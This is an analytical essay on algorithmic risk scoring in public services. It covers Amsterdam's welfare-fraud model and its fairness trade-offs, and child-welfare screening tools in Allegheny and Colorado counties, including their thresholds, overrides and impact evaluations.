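Amsterdam decided that groups should share the burden of wrongful investigations equally. It measured this with what Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share, which is the number of people in a group who were wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. The false positive rate divides the same number by only those group members who should not have been flagged. The table uses results for the city's first model to show how much the choice of measure matters.

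| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% worse off by the city's measure and 70% worse off by the false positive rate, but the share of flags that were wrong was higher for Dutch applicants. The figures also imply that 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the others were labelled as worth investigating. Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7%, so these applications are very unlikely to have been representative of ordinary ones.

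Even with equal false positive shares, non-Dutch people whose applications were in order would have been about 1.3 times as likely to be flagged as their Dutch counterparts. People with applications in order made up 40% of the non-Dutch group and 53% of the Dutch group, so the same false positive share would have fallen on a smaller part of the non-Dutch group.

The city rejected the share of flags that were wrong as a fairness measure because it thought this mainly measured the model's efficiency. openresearch.amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), which sets out the city's procedure for such choices, tells project teams to pick a definition of fairness using a "fairness tree", a chart developed at the University of Chicago. The city used the same chart for a model of illegal holiday rentals and again chose to compare errors, because investigations burden the people investigated.

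#### Why the measures conflict

A city has to choose among fairness measures because a model that makes mistakes usually cannot satisfy all of them when base rates differ. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, and 30% of the first group and 15% of the second have applications worth investigating. In both groups, the model finds 60% of these applications and has a precision of 50%, meaning that half of its flags are correct.

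| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating | 300 | 150 |
| Correctly flagged | 180 | 90 |
| Wrongly flagged | 180 | 90 |
| Share flagged | 36% | 18% |
| False positive share | 18% | 9% |
| False positive rate | 25.7% (180 of 700) | 10.6% (90 of 850) |

The model is equally precise and equally thorough in both groups, but an applicant with nothing to investigate is 2.4 times as likely to be flagged in the first. To see why, let b be the base rate, r the share of true cases found and p the precision. The model correctly flags a share br of the group, and for every correct flag it makes (1 − p) / p wrong ones. This gives

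false positive share = b × r × (1 − p) / p

false positive rate = [b / (1 − b)] × r × (1 − p) / p.

If r and p are the same in the two groups, both measures are higher in the group with the higher base rate, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly or finds no true cases.

If the city lowered the first group's false positive share to 9% without changing the precision, it would find only 30% of that group's true cases and miss 210 of them instead of 120. Whether this is fair depends on how a flag affects people. The first group benefits if a flag mainly brings an unpleasant investigation, but loses protection if it mainly saves people from debt. Amsterdam justified the model as a protection against debt, but its fairness measure covered only the burden of wrongful investigation.

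The formulas rule out equality on all the measures at once, but a flawed model can sometimes improve on several of them together. They therefore don't support Lighthouse Reports' stronger claim that reducing one kind of gap is mathematically guaranteed to widen another.

### The first test and the reweighted model

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants, to decide which flags were correct. Besides the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, they found that the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women.

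The city also examined its caseworkers' decisions, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

The team expected the city to cancel the project if they couldn't correct the bias, so they reweighted the training data. They gave more weight to Western applicants whose applications were worth investigating and to non-Western applicants whose applications were not, and less weight to everyone else. This example uses invented numbers to show one common way to set the weights.

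| Training cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 400 | 1.25 | 500 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 600 | 0.83 | 500 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 600 | 0.83 | 500 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 400 | 1.25 | 500 |

An error on a case with a weight of 1.25 counts 1.25 times as much during fitting. Before weighting, 40% of the Western cases and 60% of the non-Western cases were worth investigating. After weighting, the share is 50% in both groups, so the model is less likely to add points for characteristics that are common among non-Western applicants.

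The reweighting worked on the city's chosen measure. In the second test, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost the same, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. De Koning, who joined after the reweighting, said, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process."

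After reweighting, men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, and the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of wrong flags increased substantially. The city had not checked for bias against parents, but full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than people without children, and reweighting widened that gap too.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials in writing that balancing errors by migration background would not guarantee fair treatment of migrant women, and that correcting for migrant women might still leave those in certain postcodes worse off. Analysts can test more combinations of characteristics, but each combination contains fewer people, so unfair treatment becomes harder to detect.

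Reweighting also doesn't correct any labels. Suppose 100 of the 600 non-Western applications labelled as worth investigating got that label only because caseworkers were too suspicious. After weighting, those 100 count as 83 and the other 500 as 417, so one in six of the labels is still wrong. If the test data contain the same mistakes, flagging a wrongly labelled applicant counts as correct. The model can therefore pass a test of equal errors while repeating the caseworkers' misjudgments. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam's Civic AI Lab, which the city says it consulted, sees the same risk in any model trained on past investigations.

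Even perfectly consistent labels would not have measured how much debt an investigation prevented. The fairness requirement constrained the distribution of the model's errors in predicting investigation-worthiness, but it gave the city no reason to reconsider whether that was the right thing to predict.

### The pilot of 2023

The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023. (The city's register entry gives April to July, openresearch.amsterdam April to August, and Lighthouse Reports June to August.) The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. An enforcement officer first checked whether a flagged application needed one. If it did, a second officer investigated, and an employee of the income department made the final decision.

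The direction of the bias reversed. The table shows whom each process wrongly flagged more often.

| Process | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children. It was supposed to send fewer people for investigation than caseworkers did, but it sent more. At their usual rate of about 7%, caseworkers would have flagged around 110 of the 1,600 applications. The model's flags were about as likely to be justified as theirs.

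Much of the increase probably came from the training data, in which, as in Rotterdam, positive cases were far more common than among ordinary applications. If 7% of applications were worth investigating, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a probability of about 9% after the same base-rate correction. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have reduced the number of flags by raising the threshold, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

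The reweighting may have overcorrected. The analysts had balanced a set of old investigations, and the same weights would not necessarily produce balance among ordinary applicants in a different year. Chance may also have contributed. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, the model would have had to wrongly flag about 320 people before a 22% gap between the sexes could be reliably distinguished from chance. This number is one in five applicants and nearly three times the total that caseworkers would usually have flagged.

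This uncertainty may help reconcile two accounts of the pilot. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city could not determine from the bias analysis whether the model discriminated. The journalists' figures show a clear reversal, but in a small sample this is weak evidence of a lasting bias against women or Dutch nationals. It is better evidence that the balance achieved in the second test was fragile.

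The two accounts are harder to reconcile on performance. According to the city's platform, the model seemed to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes the model as no more effective than the caseworkers. The journalists' account is more convincing because it rests on detailed counts that the city ran for them, although the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. The platform gives no figures, and its description resembles what the city said about the model before the pilot.

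It is also unclear how directly the model can be compared with caseworkers. Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening, which left the city without a comparison from the same months. The procedure in the register fits Lighthouse's account better, since enforcement officers checked the model's flags instead of screening every application. Staff in the income department could still refer applications the model had not flagged, but otherwise the city would not have learned what the model missed.

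### Why the city stopped

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. The city had required certainty that the model would not discriminate unintentionally, and he could not provide it. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The council agreed in April 2024 to end the project. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

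De Koning accepted that the team could not be sure the model wasn't discriminating, but he and others wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, was uneasy about going back to caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why the city held a model to a higher standard than its staff, whose bias it had made no systematic attempt to correct. In October 2023, some weeks before Groot Wassink's announcement, the city's executive had made a similar argument in a letter to the city's court of audit, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (Municipality of Amsterdam, 2023). The executive wrote that well-designed algorithms can reduce bias, and agreed with the auditors that human bias is at least as hard to detect. The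 city has promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times.

Van der Vliet said the Participation Council, which opposed Smart Check, had always considered the caseworkers' existing process discriminatory. In early November 2023 de Zwart had advised the city to stop because the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that the model was useful or necessary enough to justify that risk.

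The second reason is stronger. No pilot of 1,600 applications could have proved a model free of discrimination, and the caseworkers could not have met that standard either. But a model that sends more people for investigation without finding a higher share of real problems does not achieve the city's aims, even if it distributes its mistakes evenly. Another year of work might have fixed the threshold and perhaps the balance between groups. The city would also have had to record how much overpayment each investigation prevented in order to learn whether the model kept people out of debt.

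Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, thought the many protocols had hidden political questions, such as when profiling is justified at all. She also recalled a colleague's suggestion that the city could have spent the money on staff to contact residents in person. Bodaar, who had supported the project, said in 2025 that the city would not use AI to assess welfare applicants again. De Zwart proposed instead trying to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. A model that did this would need new data as well as a new target, because the city's 3,400 training cases covered only people it had already investigated.

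## Turning scores into action: thresholds, defaults and overrides

Amsterdam's welfare model referred applications scoring above 0.56 for investigation. A higher cut-off would have led the city to investigate fewer people and miss more of the cases it wanted to find. The rule for acting on a score is therefore part of a system's objective, because it determines how many needless investigations an agency will carry out to find one more that was needed.

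### The value judgement in a threshold

Let p be the probability that a family needs an investigation, B the benefit of investigating a family that needs it, and C the harm of investigating one that does not. The expected benefit of an investigation is pB and the expected harm is (1 − p)C. The agency should act when pB is at least (1 − p)C, which means when

p ≥ C / (C + B).

If B and C are equal, the threshold is 50%. If a needed investigation does nine times as much good as a needless one does harm, the threshold is 10%. By the same formula, an agency that acts at a threshold p behaves as if B / C were (1 − p) / p, whether or not anyone has thought about the ratio.

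*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a tool for screening referrals in a large Colorado county, which Allegheny County Department of Human Services identifies as Larimer County. Like Allegheny's tool, it predicts removal from home within two years and gives scores from 1 to 20. A score of 15 meant a 14% chance of removal. Investigating every child with that score is justified only if the benefit of a needed investigation is at least about six times the harm of a needless one (0.86 / 0.14).

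The same score can imply different values in different places. A score of 20 meant a 48% chance of removal in the Larimer tool and about 55% in Allegheny's test data. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) reports 35% for Douglas County, also in Colorado. A threshold of 20 would imply a ratio of about 1.1 in Larimer, 0.8 in Allegheny and 1.9 in Douglas.

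The weakest step in these calculations is treating a removal as the sign that a family needed an investigation. An investigation can help a family that keeps its children, and a removal doesn't prove that the investigation did any good. Suppose that for every child a court removes, one other child with the same score benefits just as much from an investigation. The chance that a child scoring 15 needs one then doubles to 28%, and the implied ratio drops from six to 2.6. An agency has to decide what its target stands for before it can choose a threshold sensibly.

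Many agencies instead set the threshold by how many referrals their investigators can handle. Larimer's teams investigated about 30% of referrals. If scores were spread evenly, the top 30% of children would be those scoring 15 or more. A county that filled its investigators' time from the top of the list would then end up with the six-to-one ratio because of its budget rather than a deliberate value judgement.

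### Allegheny's default decisions

Allegheny County attaches default decisions to the highest and lowest scores. The defaults have changed with the tool.

| | Default is to investigate | Default is to close |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 (2016) | A child's removal score is 18 or more | None |
| Version 2, as the county described it in 2019 | The highest score is 18 or more and a child is 16 or younger | The highest score is 10 or less and every child is at least 12 |
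| Rules in 2024 | The highest score is 18 or more and a child is under 16 | The highest score is 12 or less and every child is at least 7 |

In version 2, a screener who opens a referral in either group sees the label "high-risk protocol" or "low-risk protocol" instead of a number. A supervisor who wants to close a high-risk referral without an investigation has to override the default and justify the decision in writing. For the remaining referrals, 72% of the total in the county's 2019 figures, the screener sees the score on a bar that runs from green to red, with no recommendation.

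The county's test results give a rough idea of the values behind the defaults. Among the referrals that the 2019 low-risk rule would have closed, 7.6% were followed by at least one removal, compared with 43% to 48% of those that the high-risk rule flagged. If removals measured need, closing the low-risk referrals would make sense only if B were less than about 12 times C, and investigating the high-risk ones would make sense if B were more than about 1.1 to 1.3 times C. People with very different views of how much harm an investigation does could therefore accept both defaults.

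The county later widened the low-risk rule without needing a new target or a more accurate model. It raised the maximum score from 10 to 12, which by construction increased the share of child-referral records in the score range from 50% to 60%, and it extended the rule to families with children aged 7 to 11. The original rule covered 4% of referrals, mainly because most referrals include a child under 12. Allegheny County Department of Human Services attributes changes in its rules to its leadership, frontline staff and continuing data analysis, but its 2024 paper doesn't give the reason for this change or the share of referrals the wider rule covers.

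A default that wrongly closes referrals is also harder to discover than one that wrongly sends them to investigation. An investigator who visits a family needlessly records that they found nothing. But if staff close a referral about a child in danger, nobody visits, and the county learns of the mistake only if someone calls again or the child comes to serious harm.

### The highest-scoring child and large families

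Scores of 18 to 20 cover 15% of child-referral records, but version 2's high-risk rule flagged 24% of referrals. The percentages differ because a referral gets the score of its highest-scoring child, and many referrals concern several children.

The table shows how this works if every child has a 15% chance of scoring 18 or more and a 60% chance of scoring 12 or less, siblings' scores are independent, and the age limits don't apply.

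| Children on the referral | At least one scores 18 or more | All score 12 or less |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 60% |
| 2 | 28% | 36% |
| 3 | 39% | 22% |
| 4 | 48% | 13% |

If siblings always had identical scores, the figures would stay at 15% and 60% whatever the size of the family. Siblings share parents and many inputs, so the truth lies between these extremes, which is consistent with the 24%. An additional child can raise a family's score but can't lower it, provided the other children's scores stay the same. A large family is therefore more likely to meet the default to investigate and less likely to meet the default to close.

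Giving large families more attention can be fair if a county wants to find households where any child is in danger. Suppose one referral concerns a single child with a 40% chance of removal, and another concerns three siblings with a 25% chance each. The highest-score rule ranks the single child first. But the chance that a court removes at least one of the three siblings could be as high as 58%, if their risks were independent, and one visit could protect all three. The county would need to estimate that probability for each household instead of using the highest individual score.

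The ACLU lists other ways to present the scores, such as showing one for each child or only the score of the child whom the caller was worried about. The second option would be difficult in Allegheny, where staff have to assess every child on a referral and the county itself has called its labelling of some children as alleged victims "somewhat arbitrary". Showing every score avoids this problem and keeps information that the single label hides. The Larimer tool showed every score, although it displayed the highest most prominently. It also displayed the predicted chance of removal, but the teams seem to have discussed only the score.

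The 20-point scale can also mislead. In Larimer, the chance of removal rose from 14% at a score of 15 to 48% at a score of 20, while scores below 15 covered the range from under 0.5% to about 14%. A screener who reads 10 as the midpoint between safe and dangerous will greatly overestimate the chance of removal. In a 2018 analysis quoted by the ACLU, Chouldechova's team called the choice of 20 equal groups "not a principled decision".

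### When the screen showed the wrong score

A software fault in the first version of Allegheny's screening tool made it possible to study whether staff would follow a mistaken score. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, for example for a family's past records, so staff sometimes saw a different score from the one the model should have produced. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the correct scores. They studied 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those that staff had to investigate by law and those about families already under investigation.

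The researchers looked for automation bias, which means following a machine's recommendation despite evidence that it is wrong, and algorithm aversion, which means ignoring its recommendations after seeing it make mistakes. They found neither in a strong form. The county investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after it adopted the tool, but it chose different ones. Among referrals whose correct score made investigation the default, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

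Staff often departed from scores that were wrong. They investigated 66% of all referrals that the screen marked for investigation by default, but 57% of those marked by mistake. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the referrals whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. Among the referrals they visited in that range, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

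Staff could still read the underlying records, including those the software had counted as zero, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that both facts helped, and ask whether people hired later would do as well. The tool showed only a score, not its inputs. Displaying the inputs might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded staff that they didn't need to open the original files.

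Among referrals that should have carried the default, staff investigated about the same share whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low. If the label had caused the rise from 58% to 71%, staff should have investigated a smaller share of the referrals that wrongly lacked it. Introducing the tool may have led screeners to read families' histories more carefully in general, or there may have been too few badly wrong scores to reveal a difference.

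The fault shows that experienced staff can correct errors in a model's inputs, but not that they can correct a poor target, because the researchers measured mistakes against the score the same model should have produced. If removals are a bad guide to danger, so is that score, even when a screener correctly reconstructs it from the files.

### Different goals for the screener and the score

The tool estimates the chance of a removal over two years, while a screener has to decide whether the allegation in today's call requires a visit. The score may be high because a family has a long history, even though the caller reports something harmless, or low because the family has no history, even though a child is in immediate danger. In Larimer's training, staff learned that they had to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family had no record, and should not investigate an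 allegation that fell short of the legal definition, however long the record.

The first version of Allegheny's tool did not use the allegation as an input. The county added allegation types in version 2, partly because screeners relied on them so heavily. A category such as "caregiver substance abuse" still leaves out most of what a caller says, including whether the parent was driving the child at the time.

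Anna Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed Allegheny's screeners. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the researchers found that screeners used the details of an allegation to work out what was happening in the family, then decided whether to rely on the score. The screeners didn't know which data the tool used or how it weighed them, and some reran it with slightly different information to see what would change. Some also felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. Saxena and Guha add that screeners made a collaborative game of learning about the tool. People who have to work out for themselves how a score is produced are poorly placed to know when to distrust it.

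Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions staff made between 2016 and 2018 with those the scores alone would have produced. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with better data from the county. Investigating every child in the high-risk range would have covered 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children. Staff using the tool investigated 50.2% of Black children and 43.1% of white children, a gap of 7.1 percentage points instead of 17.9.

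The size of that reduction depends partly on the threshold. The hypothetical rule would have led to investigations of 58% of all children, more than staff investigated. A stricter rule, limited to referrals marked for default investigation, would have covered 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children, a gap of 11.7 points. Staff still had the smaller gap, but comparing them with the looser rule makes their advantage look larger.

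The corrected data also reversed a finding about accuracy. In the original analysis, the tool alone was correct for 51.0% of children, and staff using the tool were correct for 46.5%. In the corrected analysis, the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about which is more accurate. They also object to measuring staff against the tool's own target, which they liken to judging a player at "a game they are not actually playing". Their objection is fair when screeners reject a score out of concern for immediate safety. It would be a poor excuse if the screeners also judged immediate safety badly, which the study did not measure.

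### Caseworkers' recorded discussions

Most studies infer from records how staff used a score, but Eiermann and colleagues transcribed 41 team meetings in Douglas County, covering 207 referrals and held soon after the tool arrived. Teams discussed each referral, reached a provisional decision and only then opened the score, if the trial had given them access to it. Staff had received three hours of training.

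When a score agreed with the team's decision, the team accepted it, and the researchers never saw anyone question it. Teams mostly ignored scores in the middle of the range. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another described such scores as useless. The screen also showed the probability of removal, but no team used a probability as a threshold. Any score below 9 meant a probability under 5%, so a score in the middle of the scale did not mean a nearly even chance of removal.

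When the team disagreed with a score, the caseworkers usually explained why the tool was wrong. Some of their explanations were sound. They kept a referral closed despite a score of 19 because the family's problems were in the past and the agency had already investigated them. In other cases they pointed out that a family was already working with a social worker, or that the score reflected allegations against a parent the child did not stay with overnight. All these facts affect how much a new investigation would achieve.

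Teams often attributed scores to parents' criminal records, which this tool did not use. One caseworker, for example, thought a score was probably low because the family's only history was a drink-driving charge. Staff also speculated that the tool was especially sensitive to alcohol or to abuse of young children, but had no way to check.

The researchers found only two cases in which a score changed a decision. In one, a team was about to close an ambiguous report of physical abuse when it saw a score of 16, and a caseworker argued for taking the child's cuts more seriously. In the other, a team had decided to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had another open referral. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker told the colleagues reviewing the open referral about the new allegations and proposed a single investigation of both. Across the referrals, the researchers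 found no significant association between the score and the decision to investigate.

The study covers one county in the tool's early days, and the staff knew that researchers were recording them. The order of the meeting probably mattered too, because Douglas showed staff the score only after they had reached a decision and had a reason to defend it. A county could show the score before the discussion instead, but staff might then look for reasons to agree with it.

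### Do overrides repair the target or waste the score?

In the Douglas transcripts, staff accepted a score when it agreed with their judgment and found fault with it otherwise. Taken alone, this suggests that they waste much of the information in the score, but the behaviour could be sensible if the team had more information about the present allegation than the tool did. To find out which is true, researchers need to know what happened to the children whose high scores staff did not act on.

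Grimon and Mills could check this in Larimer, where teams of about five people saw the score for a random set of families. Seeing the score did not lead these teams to investigate more of the high-scoring children, whereas in the wider Douglas trial staff who saw it were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases. Whether or not the Larimer teams saw the score, their decisions were barely related to it. Grimon and Mills then looked at kinds of hospital visits associated with maltreatment, such as those for injuries, among children whom teams had screened out. For children with a score of 20, an index of these visits was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams had not seen the score, but only about 0.1 above when they had.

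The rate could stay the same while the choices improved. Suppose teams investigate three of every ten children who score 20. With the tool they still investigate three, but more often the three in most danger. The teams' notes may help explain the improvement. When the score was available, teams more often mentioned siblings, custody and changes over time. Grimon and Mills think that a summary of the family's history left staff freer to consider the new allegation in light of it. Teams may also have considered how much another visit would add, since 30% of the children with the highest score had already been investigated in the previous year.

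These results weaken the case for a mandatory rule like Allegheny's. When the teams worked without the tool, investigating every child who scored 20 would have reached children in serious danger whom they had missed. Once the teams could see the score, few such children remained among those they screened out. Grimon and Mills also estimated that choosing whom to investigate by score alone would have done no better than the teams with the score, even on assumptions that favoured the algorithm.

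The evidence is less firm for any one score. The improvement among screened-out children who scored 20 had a p-value of 0.07, so chance could plausibly explain it. Larimer's teams also had more time and more people for each decision than a single call screener has, and their tool used fewer kinds of data than Allegheny's. By contrast, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports that in a trial of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, showing supervisors a score led to more foster-care placements and services for the highest-risk children and little change for the rest. If a county trains its model on removals, the extra placements also become labels in the model's future training data.

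The Larimer trial supports letting staff override scores, but it also shows that staff make worse choices without a score. The most useful overrides draw on information the model lacks, such as a new allegation or a recent investigation. A guess about how the tool works is a bad reason to override it, and better training could prevent some of these overrides. A county can distinguish the two kinds of override only if it records why staff disagreed with the score. Allegheny already requires written reasons for closing a high-risk referral, and it could also ask for them when staff open a low-risk one.

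The county plans to give screeners feedback on which of their overrides improve or weaken performance. If it measures performance by later removals, a screener who correctly judged that a high-scoring family needed no visit could get a bad mark because a court removed a child 20 months later for an unrelated reason. The feedback would then train staff to predict removals, as the model does, and the county would lose its main protection against a badly chosen target. It could instead have outside reviewers blindly assess a random sample of overrides, as suggested earlier for referrals, and investigate a small random share of the referrals that the low-risk default would close.

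## Measuring whether the system served its goal

A model's accuracy doesn't show whether it protects children. A model can predict removals accurately without making any child safer, and one that predicts them only moderately well can still draw attention to a child whom staff would have overlooked. To measure a score's effect, evaluators have to compare what happened to families when staff had the score with what would have happened without it.

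### Three kinds of comparison

The simplest method is to compare outcomes before and after the launch, but other things change too. Around the time Allegheny County put its tool fully into use in late 2016, it stopped requiring staff to visit a household before closing a referral if the youngest child was aged 4 to 6. It also began asking call screeners, who had mainly collected information for supervisors, to recommend decisions. Meanwhile, the number of children in discretionary referrals rose from about 1,600 a month to about 1,900.

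Evaluators can remove some of these influences by also tracking cases the tool doesn't touch. Pennsylvania requires counties to investigate every report of abuse as state law defines it, so the score plays no part in screening those reports. If both kinds of referral would otherwise have changed alike, the effect of the tool is

(change in discretionary referrals) − (change in mandatory referrals).

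Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]*, published in 2023, found that after the tool's launch, investigations of discretionary referrals became 20% less likely to end with the county opening a case for services. The drop for mandatory referrals was 18.4%, so something other than the tool probably caused nearly all of the decline.

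A randomised controlled trial (RCT) is stronger still, because chance decides for which families staff see the score, and anything else that changes affects both groups. Allegheny County never ran one. Its Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) describes the evaluation's methods as "less robust than a gold-standard RCT".

### When the agency produces the outcome

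A good comparison is not enough if the outcome measure is poor. If removals fall after a county adopts a score, investigators may have reached families early enough to help them, or staff may have closed referrals about children in danger without investigating. Removals would fall in both cases. Re-referrals have a similar problem. Teachers and social workers who are in touch with a family make many of the calls, and an investigation can bring a family into contact with more of them, so re-referrals can rise even if the children are no less safe.

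A fall in confirmed allegations can have very different explanations, as two studies show. Wu (2025), in *Routinized Deference*, used national records and found that counties which adopted screening algorithms did not investigate more often but confirmed substantially fewer allegations. Wu attributes this to lost agency capacity, with hurried staff deferring to the score instead of analysing the case. Eiermann, in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, studied 121 counties in eight states and found that risk tools used during investigations reduced confirmations by about 1%, mostly among lower-risk children. That pattern would also fit investigators who had stopped confirming weak allegations. A more careful count of confirmations would not show which explanation is right.

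Evaluators need outcomes recorded by someone outside the agency. The builders of Allegheny's tool used such outcomes when they checked its scores against injuries recorded by hospitals. A randomised trial that measures only child removals reliably shows whether the score changes removals, but the county may have wanted to know something else.

### Allegheny's first evaluation

The county hired two Stanford researchers to study the first version of its tool. Their report, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), compared about 31,000 children referred between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 referred between December 2016 and May 2018. It left out the first four months of use, when the software often produced no score for families whose children were new to the county's files.

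A decision to investigate counted as accurate if the county then took further action or someone reported the child again within 60 days. A decision to close a referral counted as accurate if nobody reported the child again in that time.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate decisions to investigate, all children | 42.9% | 46.6% |
| White children | 39.3% | 46.4% |
| Black children | 47.3% | 47.5% |
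| Accurate decisions to close, all children | 85.0% | 84.3% |
| White children | 84.1% | 83.8% |
| Black children | 84.4% | 83.0% |

The gain was about 24 more accurate investigations a month, almost all of white children. After allowing for earlier trends, the researchers found that accuracy jumped by about 10 percentage points at the launch, then fell by about half a point a month. Decisions to close referrals became slightly less accurate, though the change for children overall could be due to chance. Among the 11 screeners who handled enough referrals to compare, decisions did not become significantly more consistent.

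The definitions are odd because a second call counts as a success if staff investigated the first one and as a failure if they closed it. A neighbour who keeps phoning therefore raises the measure for investigated calls and lowers the one for closed calls. "Further action" is also the agency's own decision, so the table would look much the same if caseworkers had simply started opening cases more readily for white families.

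Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* called the results somewhat disappointing for people who had hoped for a larger gain in accuracy, but said the results did not support fears of wider racial disparities in investigations. That is a fair summary. The gap between the shares of Black and white children whom staff screened in narrowed from 9.4 percentage points to 7.4. The evaluation was already out of date when it appeared in March 2019, because the county had replaced the first version of the tool, including its re-referral score, in late 2018.

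### The second evaluation and the "100%" figure

In a second evaluation, the same researchers studied a later version of the tool. They compared the period before the launch with the 17 months from late October 2019 to March 2021, using mandatory referrals as a comparison group. About a year of the later period fell during the pandemic, and the comparison group accounts for this only if the pandemic affected both kinds of referral equally. The two periods are also more than three years apart.

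Discretionary referrals became 2 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. Staff investigated fewer children the tool rated low-risk and substantially more it rated high-risk. Re-referrals within six months fell in every risk group except the highest, but rose among mandatory referrals.

Removals after an investigation also fell significantly. The decline among mandatory referrals was smaller and not statistically significant. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services concludes that the tool may have contributed. But a significant decline in one group and a nonsignificant one in the other do not establish that the two declines differed. That would require a test of the difference itself, and the county's summary gives only the separate results.

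The summary also states that "100%" of the racial gap in removals disappeared. The figure lacks the asterisk that marks statistically significant results, and the county's text calls the evidence suggestive. It means that the best estimate of the remaining gap was about zero, not that the data rule out a gap, so quoting it without its uncertainty is misleading. The 32% reduction in the racial gap in investigations also lacks the asterisk.

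### The racial gap in removals

Three researchers, two of whom built the tool, conducted a separate study. They used only referrals made before October 2019 so that the pandemic would not distort the outcomes. In an early version of the study, they estimated that the tool cut the gap between Black and white removal rates from 4.3 percentage points to 1.2, a reduction of 73%. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services repeated that estimate in 2024.

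The 4.3 and 1.2 figures cover only the referrals that staff investigated, and the tool changed which referrals those were. If screeners start investigating more white families with long records, the removal rate among investigated white families will rise and the gap will shrink, even if nothing improves for Black families.

The published version, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), avoids this by including all discretionary referrals. Before the tool, referrals involving Black children were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to end in a removal within three months. After subtracting the change among mandatory referrals, the researchers estimate that the tool reduced this gap by 1.7 points, or 48%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 3.5 points to a tiny increase, so the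 result is significant only at the 10% level.

The evidence on screening is firmer because it draws on 79,725 referrals and a much more common event. Referrals involving Black children had been 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation, and the tool cut that gap by 3.3 points. Among high-risk referrals, where investigation is usually the default, it cut the gap by 6 points. That reduction lasted, but the overall gap widened again in later years. Mandatory referrals can't serve as a comparison here because the county investigates all of them, so this finding depends on the assumption that nothing else was closing the gap.

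Rittenhouse and colleagues also tried to check whether narrowing the gap had put children at risk. They counted a mistake whenever staff closed a referral and a court removed a child within six months. These mistakes fell from 1.50% to 1.17% of referrals for white children and from 3.02% to 2.70% for Black children. Unneeded investigations, meaning those without a removal in the following six months, fell slightly for both groups. The figures are encouraging, but the count of mistakes includes only children whom the agency later noticed, so closing a referral counts as correct if the child suffered at home and nobody called again.

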